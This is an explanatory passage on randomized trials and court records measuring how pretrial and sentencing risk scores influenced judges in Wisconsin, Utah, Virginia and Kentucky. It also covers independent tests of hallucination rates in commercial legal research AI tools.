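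The first published analysis seems to contradict the later ones because two opposite shifts cancelled out in the total. Imai and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the printout had little overall impact on decisions, and the officer did give exactly 705 signature bonds in each group. But the printout changed who got them. When the tool recommended cash bail, the officer imposed it 52% of the time with the printout and 43% without. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the officer still imposed cash bail 11% of the time with the printout and 15% without.

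The first analysis also found hints that the printout made the officer more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. The differences were within small groups in preliminary data, and they don't appear in the final summary.

### Whether the decisions improved

A decision can move towards a recommendation without improving. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested, and setting cash bail for someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest on a signature bond.

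The selective labels problem makes the second kind invisible, but random assignment allows a neat way round it. Let *s* be the share of all defendants who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Then:

unnecessary cash bail = *s* − (share who got a signature bond and behaved well)

error rate = (share who got a signature bond and misbehaved) + unnecessary cash bail

Nobody can observe *s*, but it should be about the same in both groups because case numbers sorted people at random, so it cancels when you subtract one error rate from the other. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new arrests, 22.4% of defendants in the group without the printout got a signature bond and were arrested again, and 52.4% got one and were not, so the error rate is *s* − 30.0%. With the printout, the figures are 21.3% and 53.1%, so the error rate is *s* − 31.8%. On these raw counts, the printout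 reduced errors by about 1.8 percentage points.

That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used a slightly updated dataset and adjusted for defendants' characteristics, likewise found no statistically significant change in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. The best rule they found was to show the officer the printout only in extreme cases, where most of the scores were high. Even that rule would have lowered the error rate for new arrests by only one percentage point.

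This does not prove that the printout was useless. Comparing the raw counts of new arrests gives a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points. The printout seems to have changed only about 6% of decisions, so even if all those changes had been correct, the improvement would have been hard to detect in a sample this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues do describe their adjusted estimates as relatively precise, but they present the analysis as an illustration of their method on interim data, not as the trial's final result.

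### The score on its own

The tool never decided cases alone in Dane County, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still set limits on how well it would have done so. The officer agreed with it in most cases, and the outcomes of many of those are known. For the rest, the researchers calculated the best and worst possible outcomes.

The tool would have been harsher. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the officer imposed it in about 25%, and it would have set more unnecessary bail than the officer did. The pattern was strongest for non-white defendants. (Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the same facts, was also harsher than the officer.)

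Whether harsher decisions are worse depends on how bad it is to demand bail unnecessarily, compared with wrongly releasing someone who then misbehaves. For violent arrests, the officer's decisions were clearly better even if unnecessary bail is only about a third as bad as a wrong release. For missed court dates, they were clearly better only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. The claim in the paper's introduction that the tool had a significantly higher overall error rate for missed court dates as well as for violence therefore goes slightly too far. But the tool was not clearly better than the officer at any of the relative weights the researchers tried for unnecessary bail, which ranged from one-hundredth to a hundred.

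Differences between the tools may explain why this result seems to conflict with the New York bail study, in which an algorithm identified risky defendants better than strict judges did. Researchers fitted New York's algorithm to local data, while the PSA uses the same weights everywhere. Much of the PSA's harshness in Dane County may also have come from the local formula that turned scores into recommendations. The county could have relaxed that formula without changing the scores.

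### The final results

The trial's final figures fit the interim ones fairly well. Griffin and colleagues found that the printout caused modest but statistically significant shifts towards the tool's recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of five out of six, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it wasn't. Nearly all the difference was a shift to low cash bail ($500 or less).

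None of this detectably affected what happened afterwards. Police rearrested 28% of defendants in the group with the printout and 27% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. There were also no detectable differences in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness. These results are more believable because the researchers had hoped for improvements, and particularly because Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, helped fund the statistical work.

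The team offers two explanations and calls both guesses. First, the PSA may not have predicted well in Dane County. People with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones, which is consistent with Ben-Michael and colleagues' finding that the tool alone would have done no better than the officer. Second, bail may have made little difference to behaviour. The team estimates that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

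The second explanation is enough to account for the null result. Suppose the printout changed 6% of decisions, and bail deters 5% of the people affected. The printout would then have altered the behaviour of about 3 defendants in 1,000. Some of the changes were towards leniency, which would cancel out part of that effect, and a trial of this size could not have detected what remained.

In the interim report, Greiner and colleagues found that bail decisions varied less in the group with the printout, a result that deserves more attention. They describe this effect as strong, whereas the shift towards the recommendations was mild. The reduced variation gives some support to defenders of risk scores, who say that scores lead to similar decisions in similar cases. But a single officer may have made all the decisions, so the result can't show whether scores bring different judges closer together.

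### A second trial, with harsher judges

Until recently, all this evidence came from one county, which was an obvious limitation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the same tool in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first-arrest cases. The trial randomised defendants, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Utah's judges made the decision online from a written file, without a hearing. They saw the charges, the police statement, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in half the cases, the PSA with its recommendation.

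These judges were much tougher than the tool, which recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. They granted it in 18% of cases without the printout and 24% with it.

The paper's percentages imply that Utah's judges agreed with the tool in about 42% of cases when they could not see its recommendation and about 48% when they could. The contrast with Dane County is instructive:

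| | Agreement without the printout | Agreement with it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 70% | 76% | About 6 points |
| Four Utah counties | 42% | 48% | About 6 points |

The printout changed decisions by about the same amount in Dane County and Utah, although agreement rates alone suggest that Dane County's officer deferred to the tool and Utah's judges defied it. The tool made Utah's judges more lenient overall but left Dane County's total unchanged. Whether risk scores make judges harsher or softer therefore depends on how the judges would have decided without them.

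Imai and colleagues show that whether Utah's decisions improved depends on how one weighs the harm of bail, the harm of a new crime and the regret of detaining someone needlessly. The more harmful one thinks cash bail is, the better the decisions with the printout look. They also argue that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge releases him, but the judge also needs to know whether bail would change that. Some high-risk people will be arrested whatever the judge does, and for a few, bail might make things worse.

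### How the design of a trial affects the result

Both trials tested one instrument at one stage, before conviction. Both are also vulnerable to what statisticians call spillover, because they assume that a printout in one case does not affect the decision in the next. An officer who reads hundreds of printouts may learn that the tool counts a pending charge heavily and start doing the same in cases without a printout. The tool would then influence decisions in both groups, and the trial would underestimate its effect. In Dane County, officers' use of the PSA for a month before randomisation began could have had a similar effect.

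Raji and Liu also suspect the opposite reaction. Because people like to be consistent, an officer who gets a printout in only half of cases may decide to ignore it in all of them. We would then learn little from the trial about a court that provides a score every time.

They describe three ways a trial's design could affect how readily a judge follows the tool. A judge may follow it more the more often it appears. She may follow it less if it labels too many people high risk, because she can act on only so many warnings. She may also follow it less after seeing it make mistakes. The first of these would make a trial that uses the tool in half of cases understate the effect of full adoption. The other two could make the trial overstate it, because a judge would see twice as many warnings and mistakes under full adoption and might tire of them. So it isn't obvious whether such a trial would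 understate or overstate the effect. Their mathematical models and a simulation based on the Dane County data show that the problem could matter, but they don't show that it did.

A trial with enough judges could detect spillover between cases by showing the score to some judges in a fifth of their cases, to others in half and to others in nearly all. Researchers could then check whether judges who saw the score more often followed it more readily or decided cases without it differently.

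Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The six-point effects in each of the two trials are consistent with that conclusion. But an average shift of six percentage points still means different decisions for 600 people in 10,000 cases, and the legal question for a defendant like Loomis is whether the advice changed the decision in his own case.

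### What a trial at sentencing would have to measure

Little of this applies directly to sentencing, where judges have more time, more information and more reasons to depart from a prediction of risk. A bail officer decides in minutes, while a sentencing judge reads a full presentence report, which could either draw attention away from the score or make it look more authoritative. The experiment by Skeem and her co-authors suggests that scores could have quite different effects on different defendants, which would not show up in an average.

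A randomized experiment could omit the risk score from half the presentence reports. To detect a six-percentage-point change in the share of offenders who go to prison, it would need roughly a thousand defendants in each group, and many more to compare rich with poor defendants or black with white defendants. It should record the length and conditions of each sentence as well as whether the offender went to prison, because Indiana's courts allow a score to influence how an offender serves a sentence but not how long it is. Researchers would have to follow offenders for years after release, and even then they could use new arrests only to test whether the judge prevented crime, not whether the punishment was deserved.

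In the Utah bail experiment, the defendant could not know whether the judge had seen a risk score, so the score could affect his later behaviour only through the judge's decision. An experiment at sentencing would lose this safeguard, because the defendant is entitled to see his presentence report and his lawyer may argue about the score. Researchers would therefore also have to record what the lawyers said about it.

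A trial would be most useful if it tested judges' stated reasons, which neither bail trial examined. Judge Horne said that Loomis's sentence would have been the same without the scores, and no court could check this. A trial can check such statements across many cases. Suppose judges imprison 50% of offenders when they see no score and 60% when they see one, and say in 95% of the cases with a score that it made no difference. Leaving chance aside, the score must have changed at least 10% of the outcomes, but the judges acknowledged an effect in only 5%. They were therefore wrong about the score in at least 5% of those cases, though the trial could not show which ones.

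Researchers could also have lawyers read the transcripts, with any mention of the score blacked out, and count how often the judge discussed facts specific to the defendant, such as why he lost his job or how he did in treatment. If judges who see a score discuss such facts less often, that is evidence of weaker reasoned judgment, even if the sentences are the same. If the sentences change but the stated reasons don't, those reasons probably don't fully explain the sentences.

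In a third group, judges could write down a provisional sentence and their reasons before opening the score. This would show directly which judges changed their minds. The group should be separate because committing to a sentence on paper may make a judge less willing to change it. No court could ethically put false scores into real cases, so testing whether judges notice a wrong score would have to go back to written cases, with judges as the participants and an error planted in the form.

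## What happened when courts adopted risk scores

The trials in Wisconsin and Utah tested a bail tool, but the best evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia, where the state gave judges a risk score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac used court records to study the results. They found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but incarceration did not fall, and they detected no drop in crime.

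### A box on the cover sheet

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole, lengthened sentences for violent crime and made felony offenders serve at least 85% of their terms. To free up space, the legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, quotes Richard Kern, the first director of the state's sentencing commission, as saying one of the main goals was "to divert low-risk offenders" from prison.

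The commission built its instrument from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders. The score is meant to predict whether a person will be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. It depends on the offence, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the nine added for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, the whole state began using the instrument on 1 July 2002. It applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison.

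A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets after conviction. The judge gets them with a cover sheet that shows the recommended range of sentences and, just below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A tick means the offender scored below a cutoff, which the commission originally set to pick out the lowest-risk 25%. The judge can then divert the offender from prison to probation or a shorter jail term, or from jail to probation or something similar. The score is on a later page, and the paperwork doesn't include the chance of reoffending that it represents.

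The tick also affects whether a judge must give reasons. Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who goes outside them must explain why in writing. Diversion counts as following the guidelines if the box is ticked, so a judge has to justify diverting an offender only when it isn't.

### Two men on either side of the line

Stevenson and Doleac used regression discontinuity, which compares people just below a cutoff with people just above it, to estimate how being classified as low-risk or high-risk affects sentences. Comparing all low-risk and high-risk offenders wouldn't isolate this effect, because high-risk offenders have longer records and judges would punish them more anyway.

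Suppose Dan Hill and Tom Reed, two invented 35-year-olds, have each stolen goods from a warehouse, and the guidelines recommend about a year for both. Hill scores one point below the cutoff. Reed has one more recent arrest and scores one point above it. Hill gets the tick and Reed doesn't, although they are nearly the same defendant. If people like Hill consistently get lighter sentences than people like Reed, the tick is almost certainly the cause. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

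sentence = a + b × score + c × above + d × (score × above) + other facts

Here "score" counts points from the cutoff, and "above" is 1 for Reed and 0 for Hill. The terms with b and d allow sentences to change gradually as scores rise, at different rates on each side of the cutoff, and c is the jump at the cutoff.

The method would fail if officials had adjusted scores to get particular people under the cutoff. The researchers found no pile-up of scores just below it. They also found no jump at the cutoff in age, race, criminal record or recommended sentence. This second check is the better test because the instrument's point system makes scores bunch even when nobody adjusts them.

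The working paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), found that people just inside the diversion line were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just outside it, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. The published article's *Online Appendix* (2023) gives almost the same figure for sentence length, with a margin of error from about 2% to 45%. Measured in months, the difference was 1.75, on an average sentence of just under 11. Falling inside the line therefore very probably made a difference, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

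Hill and Reed are almost equally risky, so a judge who used the score only as information about risk would treat them almost alike. The jump must come from the tick itself, either because judges treated it as a verdict or because it spared them a written explanation. We can't tell which from the study. Either way, a point or two on a worksheet lengthened sentences near the line by nearly two months on average. An error on the form that moved someone across the line could therefore be material under *Townsend*, but Loomis had no way to show that his own score contained such an error.

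People other than the judge often used the score. About 2% of felony convictions came from jury trials, 10% from trials before a judge alone, and the rest from guilty pleas. The score was available during plea bargaining, so a prosecutor could consider it when negotiating a sentence. It might then influence the sentence without any sign of this in the judge's stated reasons.

### The same number behind bars

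Judges diverted only 44% of the people whose forms had a tick. They also diverted 16% of those whose forms had no tick, according to the working paper, although *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a later law article, gives the second figure as 27%.

To find the effect on sentencing overall, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for the score with offenders who weren't, before and after the state adopted it:

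effect = (change among eligible offenders) − (change among ineligible offenders)

Subtracting the second change removes the influence of anything that affected everyone, such as a general move towards harsher sentences. The effect on the chance of incarceration was close to zero. In an earlier brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the diversion rate would have risen by up to 25% if judges had always followed the recommendation. The rate instead fell from 34% to 33%.

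People with a tick on their form got shorter sentences, but people without one got longer sentences, so the total did not fall. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Virginia's form only ever recommended leniency, but judges seem to have read a missing tick as a warning. Although the legislature adopted the form to keep people out of prison, it probably kept some people there longer. Indiana's rule that a score must not lengthen a sentence would be hard to enforce in such cases, because a judge influenced by a missing tick has no reason to mention it.

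The working paper found a small rise, of about one percentage point, in the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing, although locking up riskier people and releasing safer ones should at least have reduced crime. In the later appendix the estimate is 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Counting the three years from release instead gives a rise of 1.6 points, which is harder to dismiss. But most of the alternative measures show no clear change, and Stevenson and Doleac claim only that they could not detect a gain in public safety.

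People just above the risk-score cutoff spent more time behind bars than people just below it, and they were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. This is evidence, at least for people near the cutoff, against the idea that prison made high-risk people worse and cancelled out the benefit of locking them up.

The tool was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of only 0.579, according to Stevenson and Doleac. They tried to beat it with a machine learning model that used many more facts, including race, but reached only 0.591. Prediction is probably difficult mainly because everyone the tool scores has committed a nonviolent felony, so they are already quite similar.

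A modest benefit could also have been too small for the study to detect. Suppose the score kept 3 of every 100 offenders out of jail and sent 3 riskier ones there instead. Among offenders who stayed in the community, the riskiest tenth reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the safest tenth. Even if the swaps were all between those two groups, only about 0.4 fewer people per 100 would reoffend, which is less than the study's margin of error of about one point either way. The result is still evidence against gains as large as those in the New York bail simulation. About 12% of eligible offenders got a new felony conviction within three years, so cutting that rate by a quarter would have lowered it by three points, enough for the study to detect.

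### Judges lost interest

The jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, the period the 6-point and 23% figures cover. It had shrunk by the next year, and in most later periods the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. This decline is weaker evidence because the commission raised the cutoff in July 2004, so people with somewhat worse scores also counted as low risk. By 2016, 46% of eligible offenders counted as low risk, according to *Judging Risk*.

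Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the novelty and the effects of early training wore off, or that judges tried the tool and didn't find it useful. In *Judging Risk*, the law professors Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia's judges used the score very unevenly and were divided about it. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." In a statewide survey, only half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the score.

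The score did not make judges consistent either. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders, and the most lenient almost 70%. Some of this variation could reflect a lack of local treatment or supervision programmes, but Stevenson and Doleac also found low diversion rates in many of the state's most populous counties. Even if the formula scored similar defendants alike, their treatment in Virginia still depended heavily on the judge.

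### Were judges wrong to spare the young?

The researchers' preferred explanation for the disappointing results is that judges didn't want to lock up young people. Age counts heavily in most risk scores. The Equal Justice Initiative cites a 2018 analysis that attributed 58% of the COMPAS score to age, and quotes Stevenson as saying that people get labelled as high risk for violence "largely because they're 19 years old".

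Virginia's tool hurt young offenders, but much less than it would have if judges had always followed its recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance by giving everyone with a tick a sentence without jail, and everyone else the typical sentence for their score and guidelines. The table shows how the gap between groups changed after Virginia adopted the tool, and how it changed in the simulation.

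| Change in the gap | What happened | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration, under 23 against older | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length, under 23 against older | +12% | About +50% |
| Chance of incarceration, black against white | No clear change | +3.7 points |
| Sentence length, black against white | No clear change | +8%, but could be chance |

Full compliance would also have achieved some of what the legislature wanted. In all four alternative simulations in the appendix, sentences became shorter on average, by between about an eighth and a half. The chance of incarceration fell by 7 to 19 percentage points in three simulations and rose by 5 in the fourth, presumably because that version gave everyone above the line an average sentence and so diverted none of them. The increase for people under 23 appeared in every version. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that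 full compliance would have meant slightly more reoffending, though that estimate assumes jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score.

The pattern of leniency suggests that judges spared high-risk young people deliberately, though doing so is an error if the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime. People under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get diversion than older offenders with the same score and recommended sentence, whether or not they had a tick. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people. Unemployment raises a person's score, so leniency towards unemployed people looks more like sympathy than a competing prediction of risk. The strongest evidence is that the judges who responded most to the tick limited its effect on the young about as much as the others did, so they can't simply have been ignoring the tool.

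Alternatively, judges may not realise how strongly youth predicts crime. They would then make the same decisions as judges who think immaturity reduces blame. Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from sentencing data, but they might from the judges' reasons. Virginia judges must explain in writing why they divert someone the tool didn't recommend for diversion, so researchers could count how many explanations for young offenders mention immaturity, a treatment place or a first job. If most do, the leniency is reasoned judgment as well as a departure from the tool. Until someone checks, deliberate mercy seems more likely, because it fits a long legal tradition and how judges treat other sympathetic groups.

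Stevenson and Doleac think that judges' reluctance to jail young people may have led earlier bail studies, including the New York one, to overestimate how badly judges predict risk. However, such leniency is harder to justify where the law lets a bail judge consider only risk.

### The same freedom and race

Judges' discretion also disadvantaged black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found that, with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge, black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than white defendants, while people under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older people. A judge can defend leniency for immaturity in open court. The racial disparity is indefensible, but no judge would have to justify it because each sentence could look reasonable on its own.

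The tool also favoured white defendants, who were 11 percentage points more likely to get a tick than black defendants with the same recommended sentence, even though race is not an input. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap.

Yet adopting the tool didn't detectably widen the racial gap in sentences across the state, though the data can't rule out a relative increase of up to 12% in sentence length for black defendants. This is probably because judges were already treating black defendants more harshly, so replacing their judgment with a biased score did less additional harm.

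The results were worse in the courts that responded most to the tick, where black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants' and their sentences grew about 17% longer. The Equal Justice Initiative repeats both figures without qualification, but the first could fairly easily be due to chance. The judges who used the tool most may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the researchers treat the finding as a warning rather than a forecast of what heavier use would do elsewhere.

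In 2013 the commission revised the instrument and dropped the socioeconomic questions. Racial gaps, incarceration and reoffending didn't change. Judges were hardly responding to the instrument by then, so this is only weak evidence that the questions mattered less than critics feared.

### Political cover for leniency

Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders in July 2001, with the opposite aim. Scores above its three cutoffs raise the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and the tool never recommends a shorter sentence. People just above the first cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer.

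For people convicted of rape, however, adopting the tool reduced the chance of incarceration by about 5 percentage points and the average sentence by about 24%. Judges sentenced high scorers more harshly, but their greater leniency towards low scorers had a larger effect.

The researchers suggest that the tool gave judges political cover for leniency. A judge may lose their job if an offender they treated leniently commits another serious crime, but nobody finds out if they lock up someone who would have been harmless. A low score gives the judge a second opinion to point to. Several judges described this to the researchers, who call it the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Judges' fear of losing their jobs is reasonable in Virginia, where the legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint them.

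Political cover seems a better explanation than the idea that judges learned from the tool that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. The tool only ranks offenders against one another and gives no reoffending rates, so it is hard to see how judges could have learned this from it. But the evidence for political cover comes mostly from interviews, and political cover also has limits. In a later article, *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2023), the same researchers found that sentences for sexual assault went up. In those cases the reform had also raised the bottom of the recommended range, which made leniency harder to justify.

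If the explanation is right, the score helped some judges do what they already thought was just. That supports their independence but makes the record less reliable, because a judge who cites a low score as the reason for a short sentence may be defending the sentence rather than explaining how they reached it.

### Kentucky's short-lived reform

Kentucky's experience with bail was similar. A 2011 law required judges to consult a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could overrule that default. Stevenson and Doleac report that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

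The default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants was release without money bail, but the median judge followed it in only 37% of cases. Some judges almost never followed it, while others did so more than 70% of the time. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Virginia because it comes from comparing the same state before and after the law, without a control group. Even so, the four-point rise later reversed, which makes the result hard to present as a success.

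Stevenson and Alex Albright each found that racial gaps in pretrial decisions grew after courts adopted a risk score. Stevenson and Doleac attribute most of this growth to regional differences in how much judges used the tool. Such a gap can grow even if no judge treats black and white defendants differently, so checking each judge's decisions wouldn't reveal it. If judges in mostly white counties follow a recommendation to release and judges elsewhere ignore it, white defendants across the state benefit more.

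New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after the state introduced a risk score, but the score was part of a much larger bail reform and can't explain the whole drop. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and that two successive governors supported the reform. Kentucky's judges have to win elections, and releasing someone who then commits a crime can hurt their chances more than jailing someone harmless.

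### When overruling the score helps

We can't tell from a high override rate whether the overrides are good. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova and colleagues (2025) investigated this with 62 bail judges. The courts had assigned cases at random, and some of the judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

To find out why, the researchers collected details from case reports that the algorithm hadn't used, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and whether the defendant lived out of state. They then trained a model to predict each judge's decisions. Adding these details improved its predictions for the successful judges and worsened them for the others, which suggests that the successful judges responded to the details more systematically. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges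 of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although living out of state only weakly predicts misconduct before trial.

This study is about the best support available for letting judges overrule a score, but it also gives reason for caution, because seeing the whole person helps only if the judge notices the right things. With 62 judges, the pattern is suggestive at most. The study also defines success as predicting misconduct before trial, so it can't show who gives better sentences. It does suggest that written reasons could be useful, since a court that recorded why judges overruled the score could eventually tell them which of their reasons were good.

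### How much influence is too much?

Risk scores look better when studies from many places are pooled, but those studies are poor. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found that adopting a tool went with lower incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). An odds ratio compares the odds of something happening with and without the tool. If a court had been locking up 50% of defendants, a ratio of 0.63 would bring that down to about 39%. That drop of 11 defendants in every 100 is large, and far larger than Virginia or Kentucky achieved, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reductions small.

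However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. Courts often adopt a score along with new programmes or a campaign to reduce jail numbers, and a simple before-and-after comparison attributes their combined effect to the score. Researchers could use Virginia's records to account for such changes, so the null result there deserves more weight than the pooled figure. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles on race and found little evidence that the tools had affected racial groups differently, but they also reported a shortage of good studies. Few studies could have detected a difference, so this finding offers little reassurance.

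Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the effects of risk scores as modest at most and conclude that nothing in the evidence suggests over-reliance. They think frequent overrides and declining use in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. They are right that judges who follow a recommendation less than half the time, and less often as the years pass, aren't rubber-stamping scores.

But the jump at Virginia's cutoff is a sign of over-reliance in some cases, which overall averages don't show. Reed got a longer sentence than Hill because of a box, though the difference in their risk was negligible. Frequent overrides elsewhere don't make the difference in their sentences more reasonable. Part of the jump may come from judges avoiding paperwork. That isn't automation bias in the usual sense, but the sentence still depends on something other than the judge's own weighing of the facts. The effect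 may have been confined to the early years and a minority of cases, but the state's unchanged incarceration rate doesn't justify the sentences in those cases.

The reassuring findings may also depend on who makes the decision. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that American immigration officers almost never overruled their risk tool when it recommended detention, and its author knew of no setting in which judges had been so compliant. It suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain their compliance. Judges can ignore a score more easily than most officials can, so the Virginia findings are a poor guide to how probation officers and parole staff use similar tools.

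## Tests of how often legal research assistants are wrong

Researchers can check a risk score against arrest records, but testing a legal research assistant requires someone with legal training to read each answer and the cases it cites. This is slow and expensive, and the product has often changed by the time the test results are published.

### How an assistant answers a question

Take again the law clerk who asks whether a conviction from another state, here for burglary, counts under a repeat-offender law. Most assistants would fetch documents before writing an answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam, because the model can read the relevant case instead of relying on a hazy memory of it. They also found errors at every step in the commercial tools they tested:

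1. The system searches a database of cases and statutes for text that resembles the question, and it may fetch the wrong law. Someone asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude", which sounds similar but is unrelated.
2. The system ranks the passages and keeps the few that look most relevant. Similar wording doesn't show whether a case is still good law or applies in the right state. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching cars as current and cited the very case that had overruled it.
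3. The language model reads those passages and writes an answer, and it may misread them. Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had recognised the statute on supervision after prison as unconstitutional. In fact the defendant had argued this and the court had rejected it.
4. The answer attaches citations to its statements. The model may invent an authority, as when Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

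Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that carried a warning flag. If so, this safeguard removed the reader's best clue that the rule was out of date.

### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first systematic test of these commercial products. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later pick only questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. The answers to 70 depended on the place or date, 22 questions contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

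People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said, so an answer could reach the right conclusion and still fail. This rule is sensible for judges' work because a defendant who looks up the authority for his sentence should find that it supports the sentence. A fourth person, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

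| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |

"Incomplete" means that the tool declined to answer, missed the question or gave no sources. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it so often gave no usable answer. When incomplete answers are excluded for all three products, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were hallucinated, about the same share as for Westlaw and roughly twice the share for Lexis+ AI. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that the researchers ran without a database.

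The products also failed in different ways. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. A judge using Westlaw's tool could therefore have been shown the right case with a wrong account of it. Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a mistake, and this alone could explain much of the gap between their hallucination rates.

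Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's assistant, so the first version of the study left it out. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the company then granted access and that the Westlaw product did worse than its rival. LexisNexis advertised the results in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. It had earlier promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and it later explained that it was promising real citations, not perfect answers. Under that definition, a tool could cite a real but irrelevant case in every answer without hallucinating.

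A better objection is that the questions were harder than a lawyer's usual ones. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had eliminated hallucination, as some vendors claimed, and it clearly had not. They say their figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use. The results are a poor guide to what a judge would get today. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the test came before Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the CoCounsel product that Westlaw's owner released that August.

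### Newer tests of legal products

The most favourable recent results come from Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, collected 200 questions with reference answers from large law firms and discarded one because of an error. It put the remaining 199 questions to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to practising lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, source quality for 40% and presentation for 10%.

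The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the legal products, although the legal products had better sources. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction's law, like our clerk's question about another state's burglary conviction, but there were only 14 such questions.

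These figures are not comparable with Stanford's because graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was false. The lawyers lost marks for brief answers that left out parts of the model answer, but they got fewer zeros than the products. The study is therefore decent evidence that the products could write fuller answers than a lawyer working alone, but weaker evidence that they made fewer serious mistakes.

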